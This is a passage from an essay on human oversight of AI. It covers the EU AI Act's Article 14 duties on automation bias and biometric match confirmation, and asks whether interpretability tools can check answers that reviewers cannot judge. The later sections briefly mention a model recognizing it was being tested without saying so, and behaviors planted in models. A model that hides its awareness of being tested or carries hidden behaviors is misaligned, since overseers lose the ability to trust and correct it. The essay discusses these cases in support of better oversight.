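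The article mentions automation bias by name and requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware that they may rely too much on the system, especially when it gives information or recommendations for human decisions. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for areas such as law enforcement and border control. This is similar to double reading in breast screening.

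Overseers can be aware of automation bias and still fail to resist it, and a general warning is much less specific than the summary of typical errors that the second readers studied by Sossavi and colleagues had seen. Article 14 also sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, so a provider could offer a list of concepts and a warning about over-reliance without testing whether they help. A better check would be to give overseers cases with known errors and count how many of the errors they accept.

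None of these duties applies yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has moved the start date for many high-risk systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) gives a date of August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The original Act put AI in medical devices in this later group.

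### The only check left, or another persuasive display

If nobody can judge a system's answers, its internal concepts may be the only thing left to check. A reviewer can sometimes recognize a bad reason without knowing the right answer. For example, someone who can't diagnose melanoma can still know that an ink mark isn't a symptom. Similarly, a reviewer who can't follow a long proof might still object if the model's internal features suggested that it had copied a step from a flawed source. Karvonen and colleagues argue that tools for reading these features are most needed where no other method can check the answer. Anthropic has used these tools on such questions, for example to look for signs that a model had recognized a test without mentioning it.

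When reviewers can't judge an AI's answer, they can't check the explanation tool either. A dermatologist catches a false "black dot" by looking at the lesion, but these reviewers may have nothing comparable to look at. A list of internal features could then persuade them simply because it looks technical. Lack and colleagues add that even a faithful explanation of a wrong answer doesn't ensure that people will reject the answer.

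Afroogh and colleagues prefer expert certification to explanations, but certification is also hardest where nobody can judge the answers. They still see a use for studying a model's internal workings, as technical analysis rather than as a way to win users' trust.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest deciding between these views by testing the tools on similar questions whose answers researchers can check. How well a tool does there is some evidence of how far to trust it on questions that nobody can check. So far, such tools have helped find some planted behaviors but haven't helped predict ordinary ones, so for now a model's internal features are better suited to suggesting what to investigate than to justifying approval of an answer. Stronger evidence would come from an experiment in which people reviewed work too difficult for them to judge, with answers known only to the researchers. If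 those who saw the internal features accepted fewer wrong answers without rejecting more right ones, the features would be working as a check.
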